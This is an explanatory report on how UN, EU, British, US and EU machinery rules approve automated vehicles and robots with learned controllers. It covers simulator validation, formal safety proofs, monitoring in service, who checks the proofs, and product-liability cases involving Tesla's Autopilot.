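Many countries base their vehicle approvals on regulations drafted at the United Nations in Geneva. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they cover both fully driverless vehicles and those whose driver may look away but must take over when asked. One set, Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, Global Technical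 Regulation No. 26, falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States.

Neither set of rules binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027. The global regulation takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

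Both require a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, testing, and handling faults. According to UN News (2026), auditors must check that the management system covers the vehicle's whole life cycle. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum the rules rely more on these checks and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

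A manufacturer could use a proof to support a claim in its safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed addition to the guidance that would let manufacturers choose how to compare an automated driving system with a human driver, without presuming that any one approach is better.

The comparison is hard to express in a form that a verifier can check. An older rule, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how to do this for one situation. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision provided that, among other conditions, the time to collision is more than

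$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \ \text{seconds},$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the time needed by a car that reacts after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a difference of 12 m/s, the limit is 1.35 seconds, or a gap of about 16 metres. Engineers could prove that a controller brakes in time in every case that this rule covers. To prove that a car drives like a careful person in general, they would need many more such rules and a reason to think the list was complete.

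The UN rules also lack specific requirements for end-to-end systems, in which a single network handles everything from perception to driving decisions. In October 2026 Japan proposed a study of such systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

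### Rules already in force in the European Union

The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the approval authority to audit the manufacturer's safety management system. A successful audit is valid for at most three years. The authority also reviews the manufacturer's hazard analysis, checks how the vehicle reacts to simulated faults, and conducts or witnesses physical tests. In one test, the vehicle must keep its lane for at least five minutes while the vehicle ahead swerves and another drives close beside it.

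A test programme like this is too small to establish a low failure rate. If a vehicle passes 100 independent runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 3% under the $3/n$ rule. The manufacturer must therefore satisfy the authority that the vehicle is safely controlled in untested conditions within the operational design domain. A closed-loop proof would help because it covers untested states, at least in the model. The regulation neither requires such a proof nor rules it out.

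EU law has limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* set the technical requirements for lifting this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These requirements are close to a reach-avoid specification. The car must get from a drop-off point to its parking space without hitting any road user or obstacle in its path. Automated parking is probably the use of road vehicles best suited to a safety proof, because the car may not exceed 30 km/h and can nearly always stop safely.

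Detection is again the weak point. The tests use the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object. A car that can't detect a crawling toddler could have a valid proof and pass tests with a larger dummy, unless the authority objected to the choice of object.

After approval, manufacturers must report when a vehicle operates outside its operational design domain or fails to reach a safe stop when it needs to. They must report every year, and within a month if they have to fix the problem. These reports would provide some of the evidence needed to judge whether proofs hold on real machines. They would be more useful if they also covered cases where assumptions about sensor noise or braking delay failed.

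### How EU law checks a simulator

EU law lets manufacturers use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a track or road, but not in place of the required physical tests. They must first show that the simulator is credible. In simplified form, the assessment has nine steps:

1. **Keep track of versions.** The manufacturer stores every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval, and links each result to its version.
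2. **Show that the staff are competent.** It documents the training of the people who check and use the simulator. The authority may not substitute its own judgement of their expertise.
3. **Document the data.** It records the measurements used to check the simulator and explains how it adjusted the simulator to fit real data.
4. **State the purpose and assumptions.** It explains what the simulator leaves out and why the remaining difference from reality is acceptable for the test.
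5. **Decide how much scrutiny is needed.** This depends on how badly a wrong result could hurt someone and how much the results influence the driving system.
6. **Check the code and arithmetic.** It looks for programming faults, estimates rounding and other numerical errors, and searches for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour.
7. **Find the inputs that matter most.** It varies them and sees how much the results change.
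8. **Compare the simulator with reality.** It chooses measures such as speed or the moment when braking starts, and shows that simulated and real results agree to within a stated tolerance. The authority may run physical tests of its own.
9. **Calculate the remaining uncertainty.** It combines the uncertainty in the inputs, the fitted values and the structure of the model, and adds a safety margin where necessary.

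The manufacturer collects all of this in a "simulation handbook", and the authority decides which uses of the simulator the evidence supports.

The last three steps are easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out. Its brakes respond after 0.3 seconds and slow it by 7 m/s², so it stops in 18.2 metres. The measurements leave an uncertainty of 0.05 seconds in the delay and 0.5 m/s² in the braking rate. In the worst case, the car needs

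$$14 \times 0.35 + \frac{14^2}{2 \times 6.5} \;\approx\; 20.0 \text{ m}.$$

Uncertainty about the braking rate adds about 1.1 metres to the margin and uncertainty about the delay adds about 0.7, so better brake measurements would reduce the margin most. If a different tyre model adds another 0.4 metres, the margin should be about 2.2 metres, and a simulated run in which the car stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian should count as a failure.

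This assessment addresses many of the usual objections to simulated evidence, but it has two gaps that matter for learned controllers. It doesn't require the manufacturer to check the simulator against data that weren't used to adjust it. It also lets the manufacturer train and validate a controller in the same simulator, even though the controller can learn to exploit that simulator's errors.

Regulators could apply the same assessment to proofs. The regulation defines a model as "a description or representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, or process", which is broad enough to include the equations behind a reach-avoid guarantee. The third and fourth steps would reveal assumptions that Li and colleagues found researchers often leave unstated. The eighth and ninth would give engineers the model error they need to calculate whether a certificate still holds on the real vehicle.

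Other rules on simulation are weaker or unfinished. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, contains a very similar assessment but mostly words it as advice, using "should" instead of "shall". It lets the assessor request new tests if virtual and physical results differ too much. ISO, the international standards body, has a final draft of a standard for virtual test environments, but it doesn't cover the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, where many errors are likely to arise.

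### Great Britain's safety standard

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers will apply this test using a statement of safety principles, which the government published in draft as *Automated vehicles* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, says the statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full system should be in place by late 2027.

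Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) sets out two aims that the safety principles must serve. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and Britain's roads must be safer with them than without them.

The first aim is stricter than a comparison with the average driver. If careful drivers crash half as often as average ones, a vehicle with 40% fewer crashes than average would not meet it. The second aim depends on how many vehicles companies deploy and which journeys those vehicles replace, so a proof about one vehicle can't show that it has been met.

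The draft principles cover five themes, including vehicle control, reacting to hazards and adapting to road conditions (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). These themes concern how the vehicle drives and don't prescribe how to demonstrate this. A company could therefore offer a proof about vehicle control, for example, but would need other evidence for most of the other themes.

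### Self-declaration in the United States

US manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without government approval. NHTSA can test vehicles afterwards. If it finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, even if the vehicle meets every standard. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none specifies how well an automated system must drive.

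Federal law therefore doesn't require a company to submit a proof, a safety case or even test results for its driving software before sale. The company could later use a proof to argue that its software has no defect, but this wouldn't help if the defect lay outside the proof's model, as the software's error about the pedestrian's position did in the Cruise crash. States can add their own requirements, and California has used its permits to restrict both Cruise and Waymo.

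A system based on recalls can correct faults only after failures occur. If a fault causes one crash every 10 million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will take ten weeks, on average, to have its first. Investigators may need several more crashes to recognise a pattern. Crash reports are therefore essential, but NHTSA has streamlined its reporting requirements for automated vehicles to reduce the burden on companies. It says the change focuses reports on safety-critical information. This could make serious problems easier to spot, though minor incidents can also give early warning of a fault.

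Most federal changes under way concern older rules that assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviews how 81 standards apply to new designs such as automated vehicles. Since July 2026, NHTSA has also been collecting comments on new guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and testing. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

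The global regulation could eventually change the American approach. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start incorporating some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it can't must give its reasons in writing. Until the United States acts, American manufacturers have no federal duty to prepare the safety case the regulation describes.

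### Robots with learned safety functions

Robots sold in the EU still come under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which has no specific rules for machine learning. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will still be able to declare for themselves that most machines comply. But when a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" performs a safety function, they will have to involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national government.

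A safety function is one whose failure could immediately increase the risk of injury, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes too close. If a neural network plans the arm's movements and a conventional light curtain stops the arm, the network doesn't perform the safety function. If another network replaces the light curtain, the manufacturer may need a notified body. The regulation therefore gives companies a reason to add a simple, conventional safeguard to a learned controller instead of trying to prove the controller safe.

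The term "self-evolving" is ambiguous. A manufacturer might argue that it doesn't cover a frozen network, which changes during training but not after sale. That reading would leave a large gap in the rules, because a frozen network can fail to detect a person just as easily as one that keeps learning.

The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems not take a machine beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is an avoid requirement, and a proof could be good evidence that a system meets it, although the regulation doesn't require one.

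The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness, but it doesn't require formal proof either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists as having entered into force, postpones these duties for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, have until 2 December 2027. Under the political agreement on the omnibus, machinery follows the machinery rules instead, so January 2027 is the more important date for robot manufacturers. The Commission can add AI requirements to those rules. Road vehicles and aircraft were already outside the direct reach of the AI Act's duties.

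Technical standards set out the detailed requirements. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in warehouses and factories. Many of the safety functions on these machines must meet "performance level d", which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

The reach-avoid guarantees published so far are much weaker than that. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 60 trips an hour, each with a 99% guarantee. If every permitted failure were a collision, the robot could average 0.6 collisions an hour. For proof alone to bring this below one per million hours, the guarantee would have to limit the failure probability to less than 1 in 60 million per trip. The comparison is rough because the performance level measures failures of the safety function, not of the robot's route planning, but it shows why a manufacturer would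 still want a separate protective stop.

Legged robots can't rely on such a stop, because a robot that balances actively will fall if it loses power, perhaps onto someone. These robots may need to keep their balance controller running during an emergency stop, and that controller is often learned. A safety proof would be especially valuable here, but many joints and repeated contact with the ground make it much harder to obtain. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance actively.

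### The regimes side by side

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Who decides | What evidence counts | Role of simulation | Updates | Mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | National approval authority | Safety case, audit, tests and monitoring | Allowed if the tools are credible | New approval if an update affects the old one | Accepted |
| EU driverless vehicles, in force | National approval authority | Hazard analysis, audit and physical tests | Adds to physical tests | Authority may require new checks | Accepted |
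| Great Britain, principles in draft | Secretary of State for Transport | Evidence of safe and legal driving | Details to come | Monitoring in use, with details to come | Accepted in principle |
| US federal law, in force | Manufacturer, with NHTSA acting afterwards | Compliance with equipment standards, then defect and crash data | Manufacturer's choice | No prior approval, but recalls for defects | Ignored before sale |
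| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer, or a notified body for some learned safety functions | Risk assessment, technical documents and tests | Can support the technical documents | New assessment after a substantial modification | Accepted |

### The complaint that unproved systems get through

All of these regimes allow controllers that haven't been formally proved safe onto roads or into workplaces. In the United States, the federal government doesn't have to see a safety case first. In Europe, an authority does examine the evidence, but the manufacturer chooses the argument, the simulator and much of the accuracy standard, so the result depends heavily on whether the authority's staff can recognise a weak argument.

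Requiring a proof for every vehicle would be a poor remedy. Nobody can yet fully specify safe driving in a city, so the requirement would exclude robotaxis that appear to injure fewer people than human drivers do. It also wouldn't address some of the risks that worry road users. The motoring federation FIA stresses in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a vehicle's ability to perform a driving task doesn't ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to use the system safely.

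The complaint is stronger for narrow functions. An authority could reasonably ask the manufacturer of a self-parking car to prove that the car always brakes in time for a detected obstacle, and to measure separately how often it fails to detect one. Physical tests would then concentrate on detection and braking performance, where the proof is weakest. For wider functions, authorities could at least require a numerical limit on the failure rate for each important claim, with supporting evidence.

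### The complaint that the rules burden provable systems

Developers of proved controllers complain that a company with a sound proof must still pass an audit, run physical tests, justify its simulator and report incidents. Most of this is reasonable, because a proof about steering and braking doesn't cover whether the company maintains its sensors or responds to crash reports. The cost will be harder for a small robot manufacturer to bear than for a large car company, but a company's small size doesn't make its products less hazardous.

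The regulatory burden is harder to justify when an authority repeats work that a verifier has already done. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess learned safety functions, whether or not they have been formally verified. For a small controller with a proof, the notified body could reasonably spend less time testing the controller and more time checking the model and sensors that the proof relies on.

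Suppliers may also want approval for a driving system that they can sell to several vehicle manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper on this idea, which could avoid repeated assessments but might make legal responsibility unclear. A closed-loop proof for one vehicle wouldn't automatically hold for another, because a heavier vehicle or weaker brakes would change the dynamics. The supplier could prove the controller safe for a stated range of weights and braking rates, and each manufacturer would then show that its vehicle falls within that range.

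The best chance to reduce the burden of approval is in how updates are handled. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, partly so that authorities wouldn't have to re-approve updated AI models. For unproved controllers, this would mean relying on a company's procedures to catch new faults, and Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why that is risky. For a small proved controller, an authority could rerun an independent verifier on each update, using the same specification and model, and require a fuller review only if the specification or model had changed.

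## Who is responsible after approval

Rerunning a verifier deals with software updates a company submits, but a machine in service also changes in ways that nobody reports to an authority. Its motors wear, a supplier replaces a part, and its operator starts serving customers in a new town.

In Li and colleagues' terms, a proof concerns only the model and the design-stage material, such as the trained network. If either of these changes, somebody has to extend or repeat the proof. If the real machine or its environment changes, somebody has to check whether the proof's assumptions still hold. The maker controls changes to the model and the network, but the operator is usually the first to see changes in the machine and its surroundings.

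### One drone after approval

Suppose an authority has approved the delivery drone on the strength of a verified certificate, and a year later the maker retrains the controller on data from winter flights. The proof doesn't cover the new weights, but the old certificate may still work. Its score had to fall by at least $e$ per step on average. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the old and new commands in any state, $L_f$ the most that the next state can shift per unit of command, and $L_V$ the most that the score can change per unit of distance. With the new controller, the score still falls by at least

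$$e - L_V L_f\,\delta.$$

With $e = 0.05$, $L_V = 10$ and $L_f = 0.5$, the old certificate still proves safe arrival if the commands differ by less than 0.01. The maker has to show this for every state, not just a sample. If the difference is larger, the maker must rerun the verifier, which may not find a certificate. Outsiders can't tell that the weights have changed unless the drone reports a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if the weights change.

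A new sensor can violate an assumption of the proof even if it is better than the old one. Suppose the replacement camera is sharper but delivers each image 50 milliseconds later. At 10 m/s, the drone moves half a metre in that time. If the proof assumed a position estimate within 10 cm and the software doesn't correct for the delay, the assumption fails whenever the drone flies faster than 2 m/s. The maker's purchasing department could easily make this change without telling the engineers who wrote the proof.

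Wear is harder to notice because it is gradual. In the earlier example of a 20-second flight, the model had to predict the drone's position one second ahead to within about 5 mm. If a worn motor reduces the drone's acceleration by $\Delta a$, the drone is off by $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a$ metres after one second, so the proof holds only if the loss is at most 0.01 m/s², or 1% for a drone that accelerates at 1 m/s². The controller would probably correct for a weaker motor at the next step, and the drone might fly safely for years, but the certificate would no longer prove that it is safe. The operator has to find such wear from each drone's maintenance checks and flight logs.

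Finally, the operator expands from a sheltered suburb to a seafront town. The old proof covers only flights there that meet its assumptions, such as gusts below 8 m/s and an accurate map. The operator profits from expanding, so the authority that permits the new routes should check the assumptions too. An area can also change without any action by the operator, for instance when a builder puts up a crane beside the landing pad.

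The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) proposes five conditions for governing AI in aviation. One, adaptability, concerns whether a permission stays valid when weather, data quality or software behaviour changes. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), which combines a review of standards with expert interviews, finds that existing practical guidance for systems in service is vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

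### Monitoring the assumptions

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* recommends drift monitoring, in which software compares a system's inputs and outputs in service with those recorded during training. A certificate allows a further check, because the drone can log its score. If the proof implies an average fall of at least 0.05 per step but the logged score falls by only 0.01 over many thousands of steps, the model is probably wrong, even if no drone has crashed.

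Somebody must decide in advance how many violations are too many. Suppose the safety case allows an assumption to fail on one flight in 1,000, and the fleet makes 1,000 flights a day. The operator should then expect an average of one violation a day. If violations are independent and the authority requires a report whenever a day has five or more, chance alone will trigger a report about once every nine months. If the true rate rises to ten a day, there is a 97% chance of a report on the first day. If it rises only to three a day, the first report would take five or six days on average, so the authority should also look at weekly totals.

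Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system with no reach-avoid proof, shows what can happen when a company collects such data without a rule for acting on it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but Tesla's software let drivers use it on other roads. One owner, George McGee, received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

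In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not reply. NHTSA later found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla recalled the software in December 2023. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since the fix.

A better arrangement would set a consequence for each level of violation. A drone that detects a violation would land, and the operator would inspect it before its next flight. If violations cluster on one route, the operator would close it. If the fleet's violation rate passes the agreed limit, the authority would narrow the approval, as California did with Waymo, or withdraw it.

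However, a maker that could lose its approval has a reason to design monitors that rarely report anything. An authority could reduce this problem by testing the monitors with deliberate faults and treating missing logs as violations.

### Who checks the proof

Four kinds of people could check a guarantee before approval and after each change. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Checker | Independence | Skill | Access to the model |
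|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own engineers | Low, because a delay costs their employer money | High | Full |
| Maker's engineer with delegated authority | Low to moderate, because the maker still pays the salary | High | Full |
| Assessor paid by the maker | Moderate, because the maker may choose who gets the next contract | Varies | Whatever the contract allows |
| Public body | High, though politicians may press for speed | Often limited by pay and staffing | Whatever the law lets it demand |

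The Boeing 737 MAX exposed two of these weaknesses, since a delegated engineer raised concerns about MCAS only within the company and the FAA knew too little about the system to judge it alone. A proof makes it easier to divide the work. A public body could rerun the verifier with a small staff, because this takes computing power but little judgement. Judging whether the model resembles the drone takes experience with drones, which the public body could get from outside assessors. It should choose these assessors itself and pay them from a fee charged to all makers, so that no assessor depends on pleasing one of them.

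Makers could also publish their certificates in a form that anyone's software can check. To check one, an outsider would also need the controller's weights, the equations of motion and the unsafe set. Finding a certificate can take hours of computing, but a mistake in one is often easy to demonstrate. For example, an outsider might find a state outside the target where the score is 0.8 but the expected score after one step is 0.85. Anyone could repeat that calculation, and it would invalidate the certificate, although the drone might still be safe.

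Makers have some good reasons to resist disclosure. Competitors could copy a controller from its weights, and the equations might reveal details of the aircraft's design. An attacker could use the weights to search for conditions that fall outside the assumptions and make the drone crash. The maker's lawyers may also worry that a published list of assumptions will help people who sue.

As a compromise, the maker could publish the unsafe set and the assumptions, along with fingerprints of the other files, and let accredited checkers see those files in confidence. This loses much of the benefit of open checking, but people living under the route could still see what the guarantee covers, and investigators could confirm that a crashed drone was running the checked version.

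### What a claim of proven safety does in court

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction brought the date forward by one day. Member states had until 9 December to change their laws, but by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in five countries, including Spain.

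The directive covers software and AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Covington, 2025). A maker therefore can't escape liability by showing that it did the proof carefully. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, which depends largely on how much safety people were entitled to expect. Advertising a drone as "proven safe" may raise that expectation.

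Suppose a drone's controller was proven safe on the assumption that gusts stay below 8 m/s, and the drone injures a child in a 12 m/s gust. The maker can argue that the drone was outside its declared conditions, but the child's lawyer can reply that the maker let it take off on a windy day. The maker would have a much better defence if it had prevented the drone from flying whenever the forecast or the drone's sensors indicated gusts above 8 m/s.

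The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose documents and, where appropriate, to present them in an understandable form. For a guaranteed controller, these could include the assumptions, the violation logs and any failed verification attempts. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a court may presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if, for example, the company withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. It may also do so if technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link too difficult to prove but the claimant has shown that it is likely. A neural network seems an obvious candidate for this second presumption. A certificate that the claimant's expert can check might help the maker argue that the controller isn't too complex to examine, but it would also make any error easier to find.

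Makers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A proof would rarely support this defence, because the failures that matter most happen when one of its assumptions doesn't hold, and a maker that wrote the assumption down knew this could happen. Countries may exclude the defence, as Finland does. Reed Smith adds that companies can't use contracts to exclude liability for software defects. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves warranty claims and other separate claims to national law, so a written promise of proven safety might also give the buyer a contractual claim.

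In August 2025 a US jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash, even though the driver, McGee, accepted that he was responsible for driving safely. On 25 April 2019 he drove his Tesla through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert about them or brake. The jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages.

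The judge's pretrial order indicates how US courts might treat a guaranteed controller. In Florida, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The judge let the jury consider whether allowing Autopilot on roads outside its operational design domain was a defect. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's competing system already prevented such use. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* suggests that the jury accepted this theory. A maker whose proof holds only in certain conditions could face the same argument if it lists those conditions in a manual but doesn't enforce them.

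The judge dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. People hit by a delivery drone usually wouldn't have relied on the company's statements either. But the judge let the jury consider Tesla's public statements when deciding on punitive damages, along with its failure to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot. Exaggerating a proof could therefore add to a company's punitive damages even if the victim never heard the claim.

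She also barred Tesla from showing the jury tests in which other cars approached the rear of a target at 25 mph in daylight, because these differed too much from the crash. She allowed night-time tests at about 60 mph with an SUV parked sideways. A maker presenting a proof might likewise have to show that its model resembled the accident. A proof that a car brakes for every detected obstacle would be of little use if the dispute were about whether the car detected the obstacle.

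A product's name can also cause legal trouble. In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a case about a driver who died when his Tesla hit a fire engine, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed fraud claims based on the name "Autopilot" to proceed. The plaintiffs could use other statements only with evidence that the driver had relied on them. Tesla settled before a jury could decide the case, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A name such as "ProvenSafe" could invite similar claims.

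The Florida verdict is not final. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla says that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million.

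Business groups have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law bars punitive damages when a product meets industry standards. It also warns that companies will abandon new safety features if juries punish them for not adding more. A Florida appeals court accepted part of this reasoning in another Tesla case in 2025, when it refused to allow punitive damages and described Autopilot as "state-of-the-art".

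The warning partly applies to proofs. A maker that publishes its assumptions gives claimants a list of things to investigate, which they would not have if it had never attempted a proof. Courts could avoid discouraging proofs by treating a published and enforced assumption as evidence of care and reserving punitive damages for companies that knew an assumption was failing and did nothing. On the evidence in the judge's order, that rule would not have protected Tesla, because the company had recorded McGee's inattention and received the NTSB's recommendation.

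### Who sets the permitted risk

Courts decide who pays after an accident, but in aviation, safety engineers decide beforehand how many accidents to permit. They set the limit according to the severity of the failure, which they have to judge carefully. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) gives the example of software that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's computer. Mistaking the colour of a light has no effect on safety, but mistaking some other device for a light could start a fire.

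The probabilities in published reach-avoid guarantees have no comparable basis. Žikelić and colleagues' 93.3%, for example, is what their verifier proved, not what anyone had judged acceptable. If the maker alone chooses the figure, it will probably choose one it can prove with reasonable effort.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose a company makes 365,000 flights a year and crashes once per million flights. One crash in ten happens over the 20 homes beside its depot, and the rest are spread over 20,000 other homes. Each home beside the depot can expect a crash about once in 550 years, and each of the others about once in 61,000 years. The families beside the depot face about 110 times the risk, even if they never order a delivery. If the authority also limited the risk at any single home to one crash in 10,000 years, the company would have to cut the risk over those 20 homes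 to about an eighteenth, for instance by moving the depot to an industrial estate.

The choice of unsafe set raises similar conflicts. A company may want it to contain only buildings and power lines, while the neighbours want their gardens included. A larger unsafe set makes routes longer and may make the guarantee impossible to prove, so the company has a reason to keep it small. Verification experts have no special authority to settle this. The regulator should choose the unsafe set and the limit in public, after hearing from people under the route, and leave the company to show that its drone complies.

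Responsibility should also go to people who can act on it. The World Economic Forum points out that someone may be formally responsible for an automated aircraft without having the time, information or technical means to control what it does. A remote pilot who supervises 30 drones and has four seconds to respond would be in that position. Making the pilot liable would do little to prevent accidents, because the maker chose the response time and the operator chose the number of drones.

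### Where the four views could agree

People who disagree about the value of proofs could still accept the same rules for machines in service. Under these rules, the maker would publish the unsafe set, the permitted failure probability and every assumption, with numbers. Supporters of proofs need this list anyway, testers could use it to plan their trials, and designers of runtime guards could turn much of it into monitors. Publishing it would also answer critics who complain that the term "provably safe" hides the conditions a proof depends on.

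The machine would enforce every assumption it can measure, so a drone proved safe in gusts below 8 m/s would stay on the ground in stronger gusts. Each approval would cover one software version, set of parts and operating area. Changing any of these would require a check by someone the maker doesn't choose, then a limited release. Testers could accept a quicker check for a proved update if only a few machines received it at first.

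An outside body would have direct access to the violation logs and could restrict a fleet under limits agreed before the first flight. Supporters of proofs should welcome this as much as critics do, because a good record would count in their favour.
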